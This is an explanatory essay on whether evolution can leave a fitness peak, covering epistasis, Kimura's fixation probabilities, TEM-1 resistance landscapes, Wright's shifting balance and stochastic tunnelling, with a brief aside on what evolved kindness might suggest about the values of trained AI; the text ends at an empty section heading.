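# Can evolution leave a fitness peak? Path dependence, changing environments and the values of evolved and trained minds

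## Fitness, peaks and valleys: what the question asks

In natural selection, heritable variants that lead to more surviving offspring become more common over the generations. A variant that lowers reproduction now tends to disappear, even if it would combine well with some later change. Since the early 1930s biologists have therefore asked whether a population can get stuck on a fitness peak, a form that no single small change would improve, when a better form is only a few changes away.

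An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants it carries, and a mutation is a heritable change in that set. The fitness of a genotype is its expected reproductive success in a given environment, usually stated relative to a rival. If carriers of a new variant leave on average 95 offspring for every 100 that the resident type leaves, the new variant has a fitness of 0.95 and a selection coefficient (written s, the proportional advantage or disadvantage) of −0.05. The actual number of offspring also depends on luck, and genetic drift is the change in gene frequencies that this luck causes. Drift is strongest in small populations, much as ten coin tosses tend to stray proportionally further from half heads than ten thousand do. A mutation reaches fixation when selection, drift or both spread it to every member of the population.

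### Wright's landscape

Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, introduced the picture of peaks and valleys at a congress in Ithaca, New York, in 1932. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2015) describes it as a translation of his mathematical theory for general biologists. Wright drew two kinds of diagram. One was a network in which each point stood for a combination of genes and each line joined two combinations that differed by a single gene. With two variants per gene, two genes give the four corners of a square, three give the eight corners of a cube, and five give 32 points. Wright estimated that a real organism has around 10^1000 possible combinations. His other diagram flattened this network into something like a contour map, with height standing for fitness.

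In current usage, a fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype and counts genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. A local peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, though perhaps not the fittest of all. The less fit genotypes between two peaks form a fitness valley. When a population is large, selection is strong and mutation is rare, only mutations that raise fitness reach fixation, one at a time. The population then follows an accessible path, a series of single mutations that each raise fitness, and stops at a local peak.

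Wright described the contour map idea to R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, in a letter of February 1931, and Fisher pointed out a weakness in it. He replied that stable peaks should become scarcer as the number of dimensions grows, and he thought a single peak with ridges running along it was more likely than a range of separate hills. A genotype can change in thousands of directions, so a point that looks like a peak on a two-dimensional map may still have a way up in some other direction. Wright was not persuaded, and the disagreement has never been fully settled.

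Writers also use a point on the map to stand for different things, which causes some confusion. *The Evidence for Evolution* (Rogers, 2011), an introduction for general readers, explains that a point can be an individual or a whole population. If it is a population, the height is the population's average fitness. In another version, the axes are bodily traits and the peaks move. *The adaptive landscape as a conceptual bridge between micro- and macroevolution* (Arnold, Pfrender and Jones, 2001) traces this version to the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson. For the question of leaving a peak, it is safest to let each point be a genotype. Otherwise it is easy to confuse whether a less fit genotype lies on the route with whether the population as a whole ever becomes less fit.

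### Why peaks require interacting genes

If every mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever other mutations were present, there would be exactly one peak, and a population could reach it by collecting the beneficial mutations in any order. Bank (2022), in *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*, gives the example of ten genes with two variants each, where ten measurements would be enough to predict the fitness of all 1,024 genotypes. At the other extreme, if each genotype's fitness were random, those ten genes would produce about 93 peaks on average (2^L/(L+1) for L genes).

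The two extremes differ in epistasis, the dependence of a mutation's effect on which other mutations are present. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?*, a paper on laboratory evolution, gives a hypothetical example of a microbe that can use the ethanol it makes as a defence against competitors, but only if it tolerates ethanol itself. A mutation that increases ethanol production therefore helps a tolerant cell and harms any other. This is sign epistasis, in which a mutation changes from harmful to helpful, or the reverse, depending on the other mutations present. When two mutations each have this effect on the other, the epistasis is reciprocal. Wright had already described this pattern in his letter to Fisher, where he wrote of mutations that do harm individually but work harmoniously together.

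The smallest landscape of this kind has two genes. One has variants a and A, and the other has variants b and B. The organism, perhaps a bacterium, carries one copy of each gene and reproduces without mating.

| Genotype | Fitness | Fitness of its two neighbours | Local peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 0.95 and 0.95 | Yes |
| Ab | 0.95 | 1.00 and 1.10 | No |
| aB | 0.95 | 1.00 and 1.10 | No |
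| AB | 1.10 | 0.95 and 0.95 | Yes |

In a population where every member is ab, a mutation from a to A produces an Ab individual whose fitness is 5% lower. If selection alone is at work, the ratio of Ab to ab shrinks by 5% each generation, halving in about 14 generations and falling to a hundredth of its starting value in about 90. The same happens to aB. No single mutation improves on ab, so ab is a local peak. AB is 10% fitter than ab, and once it is reasonably common, its numbers relative to ab double roughly every seven generations. But AB is two mutations away from ab, and both intermediates are less fit than ab. A lowers fitness by 5% when b is present but raises it by about 16%, from 0.95 to 1.10, when B is present. The same figures hold for B, so the epistasis is reciprocal.

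Experimenters have measured such interactions in living organisms. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* reports on two changes in yeast evolving on scarce glucose. One disables the gene mth1, and the other adds copies of the genes HXT6/7. Either change alone made the yeast fitter than the original strain, but yeast built with both lost in competition to each single mutant and to the original strain. Here the square is reversed, with the single mutants as the two peaks and the double mutant in the valley between them.

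A fitness landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. Poelwijk and colleagues proved this in 2011, as Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review of the field. The proof is short if no two neighbours have equal fitness. Of all the routes between two peaks, choose the one whose lowest point is highest. The genotypes on either side of that point along the route are both fitter than it and differ from each other by two mutations, so they share one other neighbour, which completes a square. If this fourth corner were fitter than the lowest point, the route could go through it instead and would not dip as far, which contradicts the choice of route. So the lowest point and the fourth corner are both less fit than the other two corners, just as Ab and aB are less fit than ab and AB. Later work showed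 that a landscape with n peaks must contain at least n − 1 such squares. Where some mutations have no effect on fitness, the theorem holds only in a modified form that treats several mutations as one.

The converse is false because a population can get round the valley through changes in a third gene, as *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) explains. Suppose the example has a third gene, with variants c and C, and the four fitnesses in the table hold when c is present. Suppose also that C raises the fitness of ab to 1.02, that adding either A or B then gives 1.05, and that all three together give 1.12. A and B still show reciprocal sign epistasis when c is present, but the eight genotypes now have only one peak, ABC, and a population can reach it from abc without any step that lowers fitness.

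This can also happen in landscapes with many genes. Srivastava and colleagues point to a 2022 result which implies that a landscape with very many genes can have a single peak even though almost any randomly chosen pair of genes shows reciprocal sign epistasis. When a landscape has several peaks, the amount of such epistasis doesn't determine how many. According to *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026), landscapes with similar amounts can have substantially different numbers of peaks, because the number also depends on how the interactions are spread among the genes. An experimenter who finds one square like the one in the table has therefore found a possible trap, but would have to know about the other genes too to tell whether it is a real one.

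### Four things that leaving a peak can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether evolution can leave a peak comes from the phrase itself, which covers at least four different events.

The whole population may become less fit. In the example, Ab would drift to fixation despite its handicap, after which the mutation to B would be an improvement and selection could spread it. This can happen in a laboratory, although Rogers quotes the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins as saying that "species can't get worse as a prelude to getting better". Rogers describes an experiment in which Christina Burch and Lin Chao repeatedly cut a population of viruses down to a single individual and let it regrow, until a harmful mutation had spread to every virus. They then kept the population large, and it recovered its original fitness in several small steps. Reversing the harmful mutation would have taken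 only one step, so the population had probably reached a different genotype about as good as the old one.

Or a few members may cross the valley while the rest stay where they are. Suppose that each mutation in the example occurs once in a million births, in a population of a hundred million. Selection removes Ab and aB individuals about as fast as mutation supplies new ones, which keeps their combined number at about 4,000. They lower the population's average fitness by about two parts in a million. If one of them acquires the missing mutation before its line dies out, AB appears and may spread. Geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling. The route passes through a less fit genotype, but the population's average fitness never falls noticeably.

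The environment may also change so that the old peak is no longer a peak. If a new climate raised the fitness of Ab to 1.03 and left the other values unchanged, fitness would rise at each step from ab through Ab to AB. This idea is older than Wright's diagram. Dietrich and Skipper report that in 1895 the French engineer Armand Janet described a surface of selection that changes shape with the surroundings.

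Finally, a mutation outside the genes under study may open a new way up, as C did above. In this case neither the organism nor its surroundings have changed. The genotype ab looked like a peak only because the map left out the third gene. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* found such detours in experimental data on a protein. Some ran through an additional site in the protein, others through a different amino acid at one of the original sites. Counting all twenty amino acids leaves much more room for detours, since a sequence with two sites then has 38 neighbours, compared with two when each site has only two possible amino acids.

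A population can leave its peak in one of these senses but not in another. Among the hundred million bacteria, drift has practically no chance of fixing a mutation that reduces fitness by 5%, so a descent by the whole population is practically impossible. But a few carriers of Ab may still produce AB. Dawkins's sentence would then be true of that population, even though it had crossed a valley.

In nature it can be hard to tell whether a population crossed a fitness valley or the valley disappeared. Rogers discusses *Partula suturalis*, a land snail of the Pacific island of Moorea, whose shells coiled to the left in the west of its range and to the right in the east. Snails with opposite coils often cannot mate, so the rarer type is at a disadvantage and a population tends to keep its coil direction. In the east, however, the snails lived alongside a related left-coiling species, and left-coiling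 *suturalis* wasted effort mating with it. If this only reduced the disadvantage of the first right-coiling snails, the population crossed a valley, but if it made them fitter than the left-coiling snails, there was no valley to cross. Rogers thinks that no one is sure which happened, and that the other proposed cases from the wild are also open to challenge.

Biologists have given four main answers to the problem. The first is that selection does hold populations on inferior peaks. The second, Wright's own, is that chance carries some populations across the valleys. The third, in the spirit of Fisher's objection, is that real traps are rarer than the drawing suggests. The fourth is that changes in the environment make the way off a peak lead uphill. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because each concerns a somewhat different event. Biologists still disagree mostly about how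 often each event occurs.

That frequency also matters for path dependence, the evolution of helping and the values of AI systems. If populations usually stay on the first peak they reach, evolution is path dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of early steps as well as on present conditions. A disposition to help others looks like a step into a valley if it leaves its bearer with fewer offspring, but the returns from helping may make up for that loss, in which case there is no valley to explain. Some people also treat the evolution of human kindness as evidence about the values that artificial minds will acquire in training. How much the comparison can support depends partly on whether kindness was a likely product of selection or an accident of one species' history.

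## The case that selection holds a population on its peak

Natural selection works through differences in reproduction among individuals that exist now. In the two-gene example above, AB bacteria are 10% fitter than ab bacteria, but that advantage has no effect until an AB bacterium exists. A new Ab mutant competes only with the ab bacteria around it, and it leaves 5% fewer offspring than they do. Its descendants need one more mutation to become AB, but being close to AB doesn't help them reproduce. The Ab mutant would fare no better even if AB were ten times as fit as ab. Rogers calls selection's lack of foresight "spectacular", since populations stay on an inferior peak even when a better one is nearby.

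Luck could still carry Ab to fixation in spite of its handicap. The case for trapping therefore depends on how improbable that is.

### The chance that a harmful mutation takes over

The standard answer comes from the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura. For a haploid population, whose members carry one copy of each gene as bacteria do, his result takes the form

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here u is the probability that a mutation present in a single individual eventually reaches fixation, s is the mutation's selection coefficient, N is the number of individuals in the population, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the version for organisms with two copies of each gene, which has 4Ns in place of 2Ns, and noted that his general method also covers haploids. The formula is an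 approximation that works best when N is large and s is small.

When s is exactly 0, the formula gives 0/0, but as s approaches 0, u approaches 1/N. This makes sense because if nobody has an advantage, each of the N individuals' copies of the gene is equally likely to eventually take over.

For the Ab mutant, with s = −0.05, in a population of 100, the numerator is 1 − e^0.1, or about −0.105, and the denominator is 1 − e^10, or about −22,000. So u is about 5 in a million, compared with 1 in 100 for a neutral mutation. In a population of 500, the numerator is the same but the denominator is 1 − e^50, or about −5 × 10^21, so u falls to about 2 × 10^−23.

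| Selection coefficient of the mutant | Chance of fixation, N = 100 | Chance of fixation, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| −0.005 | about 6 in 1,000 | about 7 in 100,000 |
| −0.05 | about 5 in a million | about 2 in 10^23 |

Population size makes almost no difference to the chance of fixation for the mutation that raises fitness by 5%. About nine in ten such mutants die out by chance while they are still rare, and the rest spread. A harmful mutation needs luck all the way to fixation, and the larger the population, the longer that luck must last. The depth of the valley matters as much as population size, because the denominator depends on the product of N and s. A handicap of 0.5% hardly matters among 100 individuals, where Ns is −0.5. A handicap of 5% among 500 individuals makes Ns −25, and fixation is then practically impossible.

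The exact chance that a harmful mutation spreads through the whole population depends on how much offspring numbers vary by luck. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, compare Kimura's formula with one from the Moran model, in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. Offspring numbers vary more in the Moran model, so drift is stronger. For a mutation with a 5% handicap, the Moran formula gives a chance of about 3 in 10,000 at N = 100 and about 4 × 10^−13 at N = 500. These chances are far higher than those from Kimura's formula, but they still fall by a factor of nearly a billion when the population grows fivefold.

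### How long the wait would be

Repeated mutation might eventually carry a population across a valley despite the tiny probability per mutant, but the wait can be very long. The lecture slides *Can Evolution Cross Adaptive Valleys?* (Rogers, 2015) put the average wait for a population to shift peaks across a valley with a 5% disadvantage at about 10^6 generations for a population of 100 and about 10^23 for a population of 500, if the population size and landscape stay constant. With a new generation every hour, 10^23 generations would take more than two billion times the age of the Earth.

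In Kimura's formula, as in these figures, going from 100 individuals to 500 lengthens the wait by a factor of about 10^17. The absolute times also depend on how often the right mutation arises. If each mutation occurs once in a million births, as in the earlier example, a population of 100 produces a new Ab or aB mutant about once in 5,000 generations. At that rate, it would wait about a billion generations for one of them to reach fixation. For the wait to be a million generations, each mutation would have to occur about once in a thousand births.

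A supply that large is more plausible for a trait that many genes affect, such as body size. Lande (1985), in *Expected time for random genetic drift of a population*, modelled such a trait with two ecological niches available. He concluded that a population under appreciable selection is likely to spend a very long time drifting around its original peak.

Other theorists reached a similar view of drift. Hansen, Carter and Chiu (2000) wrote that even a population of only a few hundred cannot pass through a state of substantially reduced fitness on an evolutionary timescale, and took this as a reason to look for another mechanism. *Waiting for a compensatory mutation* models two interacting genes and finds that even starting a shift by drift is difficult and slow. More recently, *Peak shifts and extinction under sex-specific selection* described crossings by drift alone as exceptionally rare,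 requiring both a shallow valley and a small population.

If valleys are this hard to cross, living things should carry some designs that are plainly worse than an alternative. Rogers gives several examples. In men, the tube that carries sperm from the testicle to the penis loops around the ureter, the tube that drains the kidney. The testicles of our distant ancestors lay deep inside the body and moved outwards as bodies became warmer, because heat interferes with making sperm. They passed the ureter on the wrong side, and selection then lengthened the tube instead of rerouting it. For the tube to take the direct route, the testicles would have to move back into the body, across the ureter and out again, and for most of that journey they would be too warm to work well. A nerve to the voice box has a similar history. In fish it runs directly to a gill, but in giraffes it travels 20 feet down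 the neck and back, although the direct distance is about a foot.

Such examples are suggestive but indirect evidence. A poor design shows that selection did not reach the better one, but it does not show why. Every intermediate form may have been worse, or the necessary mutations may never have occurred, in which case there need not have been a valley. The effect of heat on fertility is a specific reason to believe there was a valley in the case of the sperm duct. The giraffe's nerve is a weaker case unless someone can say what the intermediate forms would have been and why they would have done worse.

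Complex organs can still evolve even if selection traps populations on peaks. The biologist Michael Denton has argued that each species is confined to an "island of function", because the parts of a complex organ are useless until they are all in place. Rogers agrees that the landscape has many peaks, but replies that the vertebrate eye seems to have evolved through small changes that were each an improvement. Many biologists hold that all adaptations arose this way, and that the ones we see are those that populations could reach without going downhill.

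### Five mutations in a resistance gene

A more direct test is to build all the intermediate forms and measure them. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, did this for TEM-1, a bacterial gene that codes for a β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. The original enzyme gives bacteria little protection against a newer antibiotic, cefotaxime, but five mutations together raise resistance roughly 100,000-fold. Four of them each change one amino acid in the enzyme. The fifth lies outside the part of the gene that codes for the enzyme and makes the gene about 2.5 times as active.

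Five mutations that can each be present or absent make 32 variants. The team built all of them, put them into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and measured the concentration of cefotaxime needed to stop growth. The measured concentration was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre for the original gene and about 4,100 for the variant with all five mutations, nearly 50,000 times as high.

A population could acquire the five mutations in 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Weinreich and colleagues assumed that a mutation could spread only if it measurably increased resistance. Under that assumption, 102 of the orders are ruled out because each includes at least one step that brings no gain, which leaves 18.

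The failures have a physical explanation. The mutation G238S, which replaces the amino acid glycine with serine at position 238, increased resistance whatever other mutations were present, by a factor of about 1,000 on average. The other four helped only in some combinations. M182T, for example, increased resistance in 8 of the 16 possible combinations of the other mutations, reduced it in 3 and had no clear effect in 5. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump together. M182T makes it more stable but slightly less active. On its own, M182T therefore had no measurable benefit, but after G238S it increased the concentration of cefotaxime that the bacteria could withstand from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. The order matters so much because of this sign epistasis, in which a mutation can help or harm depending on which others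 are already present. All 120 routes consisted entirely of mutations that jointly improve resistance, as the team stressed in the Harvard Gazette (2006), so the failures did not come from including harmful mutations.

The 18 remaining orders were not equally probable. If every helpful mutation available at a given point is equally likely to spread next, four orders account for half of all outcomes. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two orders account for half. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that protein evolution may be surprisingly repeatable.

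But the experiment found a landscape with only one peak, since each of the 31 other variants had at least one neighbour with higher resistance. The team stated that populations could not get stuck between the original gene and the best variant. A population that kept taking upward steps would reach the best variant without having to reverse an earlier mutation, because there was always a missing mutation that would increase resistance. The study is strong evidence that interactions between mutations restrict the order in which they can evolve, but for these five mutations it is evidence against trapping.

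The figure of 18 also depends on which steps are counted. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed the data with looser rules. When he allowed steps that made no measurable difference to resistance, 78 of the 120 orders became possible. When he instead allowed two mutations to occur together, 147 of 450 possible routes were accessible. Most of the extra routes were improbable. Roy calculated that two separate populations would follow the same route 7.8% of the time with the original 18 routes, if all helpful mutations were equally likely to spread. This fell only to 7.4% when he included neutral steps and made each 1% as likely to spread as a helpful one. Kimura's formula gives about that ratio when a helpful mutation has a 5% advantage in a population of 1,000. If neutral and helpful steps were equally likely, as they would be in a very small population, the chance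 fell to 1.9%. The finding that a few routes dominate is therefore less sensitive to the choice of rule than the count of 18 is.

### Later studies of TEM-1

Other sets of mutations in the same gene do produce traps. *Designing Antibiotic Cycling Strategies by Determining and Understanding Local Adaptive Landscapes* (2013) reports how well the intermediates between TEM-1 and two of its known descendants, TEM-50 and TEM-85, resist 15 antibiotics. TEM-85 was the best variant in its set against cefotaxime, the drug that Weinreich and colleagues had used, but the landscape had two peaks, and only two routes from TEM-1 to TEM-85 led uphill at every step. TEM-85 was also the best against a related drug, ceftazidime, where the landscape had four peaks and three such routes. In either landscape, a population could end up on a lower peak. No route from TEM-1 to TEM-50 led uphill at every step under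 any of the 15 drugs. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Beta-Lactamase CTX-M-1 Cluster Enzymes* found a similar obstacle in a separate family of resistance enzymes, where every route it examined under ceftazidime alone required a step that only drift could explain.

These results make the 2006 landscape look less typical. For the same gene and drug, one set of mutations gave a single peak and another gave two.

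A much larger study, the preprint *Higher-order epistasis drives evolutionary unpredictability toward novel antibiotic resistance* (Gaszek, Yildiz and colleagues, 2025), has since measured 55,296 variants of TEM-1. The variants combined 18 mutations known from clinical samples, at 13 positions in the enzyme. The researchers made over eight million fitness measurements, exposing the bacteria to ampicillin, which the original enzyme already handles well, and to aztreonam, which was new to it. Under ampicillin, the mutations interacted only weakly, and few variants did better than the original. Under aztreonam, the landscape was rugged, with extensive higher-order epistasis, meaning that a mutation's effect depended on combinations of several others.

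Neither drug was cefotaxime and most of the variants were new, so the study doesn't directly test the figure of 18 in 120. But it supports the broader claim that interactions between mutations strongly affect how this enzyme can adapt to a new drug. It also suggests that ruggedness depends on the task. For ampicillin, the original enzyme was already close to the best of the 55,296 variants, so a population with that enzyme would have had little to gain by moving.

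### What the case takes for granted

The calculations and most of these route counts assume that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises, so the whole population always sits at a single point on the landscape. Servajean and Bitbol give the condition for this as Nμ well below 1, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate per site per generation. A population of 100 with a mutation rate of one in a million meets it easily, with Nμ at 0.0001. In the earlier example of a hundred million bacteria, Nμ was 100, so AB could arise by stochastic tunnelling and Kimura's tiny fixation probability for Ab would not matter. Partly for this reason, *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* says that population size strongly influences how "farsighted" a population can be.

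The experiments also cover few mutations. Weinreich and colleagues studied five, and even the library of 55,296 variants left most positions in the enzyme unchanged. A variant that is a peak among the 32 combinations of five mutations may have a fitter neighbour through a mutation that wasn't tested, as ab did through C in the earlier example. But including more mutations can also reveal extra peaks, so it is unclear whether small landscapes overstate or understate the number of peaks.

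Finally, the case assumes a fixed environment. Weinreich and colleagues considered only selection for cefotaxime resistance, and they acknowledged that bacteria encounter many antibiotics in nature and in hospitals. The waiting times in Rogers's slides also assume a fixed landscape. He lists ridges, shallow valleys and a changing landscape among the things that could greatly shorten the wait, but he adds that nobody knows which of them matter in nature. Something must have helped in the case of TEM-50, because bacteria evolved it even though the 2013 study found no uphill route to it under any single drug. The researchers suggested that bacteria had either exchanged pieces of the gene or faced different antibiotics at different times.

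## Crossing a valley by chance: small populations and rare double mutants

A harmful mutation has practically no chance of taking over a population of 500, but it has a fair chance in a group of ten. By Kimura's formula, a new Ab mutant with a 5% fitness disadvantage has about a 6% chance of fixation in the smaller group, compared with 10% for a neutral mutation. Wright used this effect to explain how populations can leave a fitness peak. He argued in his 1932 paper that populations need drift and migration to move between peaks because the landscape is rugged.

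### Wright's shifting balance

Wright's theory applies to a species divided into many small groups, or demes, that exchange a few migrants. In the first phase, drift changes each deme's genes at random and occasionally moves a deme far enough across a valley for selection to favour the other side. In the second phase, selection within that deme carries it up the new peak. In the third, the deme sends out more migrants than its neighbours because it is fitter, and these migrants bring other demes over to the new peak.

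In the two-gene example, Ab might drift to fixation in one deme of ten while the other nine remain ab. If AB then arises in that deme, selection can spread it there. The species as a whole never loses much fitness, because only one deme has gone through the valley.

The third phase is the hardest. While the deme is mostly Ab, every ab immigrant is fitter than the residents, so migration must be rare or the deme will return to ab. But AB can spread to other demes only if enough individuals migrate. In sexual species, recombination, the reshuffling of the parents' genes in their offspring, also hinders this spread. If an AB migrant mates with an ab resident and the two genes are on different chromosomes, half of the offspring will be Ab or aB. If AB individuals are so rare that they always mate with ab, each leaves on average only 0.55 AB offspring (1.10 × 0.5), and AB dies out although it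 is the fittest type.

Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, accepted that the first two phases can occur under some conditions, but argued that populations often don't need drift to move between peaks. They objected to the third phase because barriers to migration often stop an adaptation that needed drift to become established, even where an ordinary beneficial mutation would get through, and because parts of a complex adaptation that evolved in different demes are hard to bring together. In nature, they found some support for individual phases, but few observations that the whole process explained better than ordinary selection in a large population. Artificial selection had not produced larger responses in subdivided populations. They concluded that it was unreasonable to treat the shifting balance as an important explanation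 of adaptation.

Wade and Goodnight (1998) defended parts of Wright's picture in *The Theories of Fisher and Wright in the Context of Metapopulations*. They cited field studies showing that in many species local groups often die out and migrants recolonise the empty sites. This matters for the third phase because migrants from an AB deme who settle an empty site have no ab residents to compete or mate with. They also argued that drift can help selection when genes interact. For example, once B has drifted to fixation in a deme, selection there favours A.

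The reply makes it more plausible that the ingredients of Wright's process are common, but it doesn't show that adaptations usually arise through the whole sequence. Coyne and his co-authors thought this larger claim could not be tested, because it is hard to establish that drift took a population across a valley. With the coiled snails of Moorea, for example, biologists can't tell whether there was a valley at all.

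### How a large population tunnels through

In a large population, Ab has practically no chance of reaching fixation, but the population can still cross the valley. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) analysed this process and gave it its name in *Stochastic Tunnels in Evolutionary Dynamics*. *Rapid Evolutionary Escape by Large Populations from Local Fitness Peaks Is Likely in Nature* (Weinreich and Chao, 2005) studied strongly harmful intermediates and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) then extended the theory to valleys of any depth and width in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*.

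The rate is easy to derive when the intermediate, Ab, is less fit than ab. Let N be the number of individuals, all ab at first, and let μ0 be the chance that an ab parent's offspring is Ab. About N × μ0 new Ab mutants appear in each generation. Ab has a fitness of 1 − δ, so a new mutant leaves on average 1 − δ Ab descendants in the next generation, (1 − δ)² in the one after, and so on. Including the original mutant, the lineage contains 1/δ individuals on average before it dies out, or 20 if δ is 0.05.

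Each of these has a chance μ1 of acquiring the second mutation, so an Ab lineage produces μ1/δ double mutants on average. Most double mutants also die out by bad luck while they are rare. If AB has an advantage s over ab, its chance of surviving this period is about 2s. Multiplying these quantities gives the expected number of successful crossings per generation:

rate ≈ N × μ0 × μ1 × 2s/δ

In a population of a billion bacteria (N = 10^9), with both mutation rates at 10^−7, δ at 0.05 and s at 0.10, 100 new Ab mutants appear each generation. Each mutant's lineage contains about 20 individuals in total, so about 2,000 Ab bacteria are alive at any time. They produce an AB mutant about once in 5,000 generations, and one in five of these mutants survives. The population therefore takes about 25,000 generations on average to cross the valley, or just under three years at one generation per hour.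 Until then, the 2,000 Ab bacteria lower the population's mean fitness by only one part in ten million.

This calculation counts only the route through Ab. If aB is an equally good intermediate, the rate doubles. With both routes open and mutation rates of one in a million, the hundred million bacteria in the earlier example would wait about 1,250 generations. That population is ten times smaller, but it crosses sooner because the rate depends on the product of two mutation rates. The factor of 2 in 2s depends on how much luck affects offspring numbers. In the model that Weissman and colleagues used, luck has a larger effect and the chance of survival is about s, which would double the waits.

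### When the formula holds

The formula assumes a fixed environment, a constant population size and reproduction without mating. It also assumes that Ab's fitness disadvantage, δ, is large enough for selection to keep its lineages small. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* gives the condition as δ much larger than 2√(μ1 × s). In the example, 2√(μ1 × s) is 0.0002, so a disadvantage of 0.05 easily meets the condition.

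If Ab's fitness disadvantage is far below the threshold, Ab behaves like a neutral mutation, and most successful AB mutants arise in the few Ab lineages that happen to last unusually long. Weissman and colleagues explain that a neutral lineage has a chance of roughly 1 in T of lasting T generations, but if it does, it grows to about T individuals and has contained about T² in total. The chance that a given Ab mutant eventually leads to a successful AB is then about 2√(μ1 × s), or 1 in 5,000 in the example. With the 5% disadvantage, it is only 1 in 2.5 million. Shallow valleys are therefore far easier to cross, even in populations large enough for selection to prevent Ab from reaching fixation.

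The population must also be large enough for AB to appear before Ab takes over, which in the example means more than about 125 individuals. A population of more than about 10^13 would produce a successful AB almost every generation, so the crossing would take only the few hundred generations AB needs to spread.

Suppose the better genotype requires three mutations instead of two, and both intermediates reduce fitness by 5%. The extra stage multiplies the rate of crossing by μ/δ, or two in a million, so the billion bacteria would wait about 12.5 billion generations. If the intermediates were neutral, an extra mutation would lower a new mutant's chance of success only about 30-fold, provided the population was large enough. Tunnelling is therefore a good explanation for crossing a narrow valley or a wide plateau, but a poor one for crossing a valley that is both wide and deep.

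### Why middling populations have the longest wait

The table below combines the tunnelling formula with Kimura's fixation formula. It uses the same mutation rates and fitnesses as before, includes only the route through Ab, and ignores mutations from Ab back to ab.

| Population size | Average wait in generations | Usual way across |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 20 million | Ab drifts to fixation |
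| 100 | about 20 billion | Ab drifts to fixation |
| 150 | about 150 billion | tunnelling |
| 1,000 | about 25 billion | tunnelling |
| 1 million | about 25 million | tunnelling |
| 1 billion | about 25,000 | tunnelling |

Populations of ten and of a million take a similar time to cross the valley. The small population rarely produces the single mutant Ab, but drift can carry Ab to fixation. In the large population, Ab never becomes common, but so many Ab mutants arise that one eventually acquires the second mutation. A population of 150 produces too few mutants for rapid tunnelling and has too little drift for Ab to take over.

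The table also shows when dividing a population helps. If 1,000 individuals live in 100 isolated groups of ten, the first group to reach AB takes about a million generations, compared with 25 billion for the undivided population. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, modelled equal groups that exchange migrants and found that subdivision speeds up crossing significantly only if each group, when isolated, would cross by fixing the intermediate. Under the best conditions, the whole population crosses as fast as its fastest group. Splitting a billion bacteria into a thousand groups of a million does not speed up crossing in this example, because the rate of tunnelling is proportional to the number of individuals, so the combined rate is unchanged.

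This gives Wright's first two phases a sound basis in theory, but a group of ten is unlikely to survive for a million generations, and harmful mutations would also reach fixation at its other genes during that time. The process is more plausible when the valley is shallow or the mutations are common.

A population may also have an easier improvement available. The *competition* paper considers a population that can either take a single uphill step, which leads to a dead end, or cross a valley to a better genotype that is incompatible with that step. Small populations sometimes cross the valley because drift makes them less likely to take the uphill step first. Larger populations are more likely to take the uphill step, but in still larger ones the trend reverses, because the uphill mutant takes longer to spread and double mutants can arise in the meantime. Populations of intermediate size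 are therefore the most likely to end up at the dead end.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar pattern in simulations on a measured landscape of eight genes in the mould *Aspergillus niger*. As the simulated populations grew, their evolution first became more predictable, because the mutations with the largest benefits usually won. It became less predictable in the largest populations, where many different double mutants appeared. They also report that when only one mutation can spread at a time, which excludes tunnelling, the first peak a population reaches is often highest at an intermediate population size. A population of that size can take some poor steps, but selection still favours good ones.

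### What mating does to a double mutant

Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, point out that recombination can help or hinder a crossing. It can help because Ab and aB individuals, when both are present, can mate and produce AB without a further mutation. But once AB exists, most of its potential mates are ab, and mating with them can separate A from B.

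In the example, AB can increase from rarity only if recombination splits the pair in fewer than about 9% of its offspring, because a higher rate would outweigh its 10% advantage. Two mutations within one gene usually meet this condition because recombination rarely separates them, but mutations on different chromosomes do not. According to Srivastava and colleagues, recombination therefore tends to help a population climb a nearby peak by bringing beneficial mutations together, and then to help keep it there by breaking up the rare combinations that could lead away.

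The calculation for a billion bacteria is therefore a poor guide to large animals, which usually have smaller populations and reproduce sexually. When the mutations are in separate genes, double mutants arise much less often in these animals and are much less likely to spread. The best candidates for tunnelling are large populations that reproduce mostly without mating. Weissman and colleagues mention pathogens that need several mutations to escape an immune response, and cancers that develop only after a series of mutations. They also caution that biologists know too little about natural fitness landscapes to say how common valley crossing is.

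### Experiments with divided and small populations

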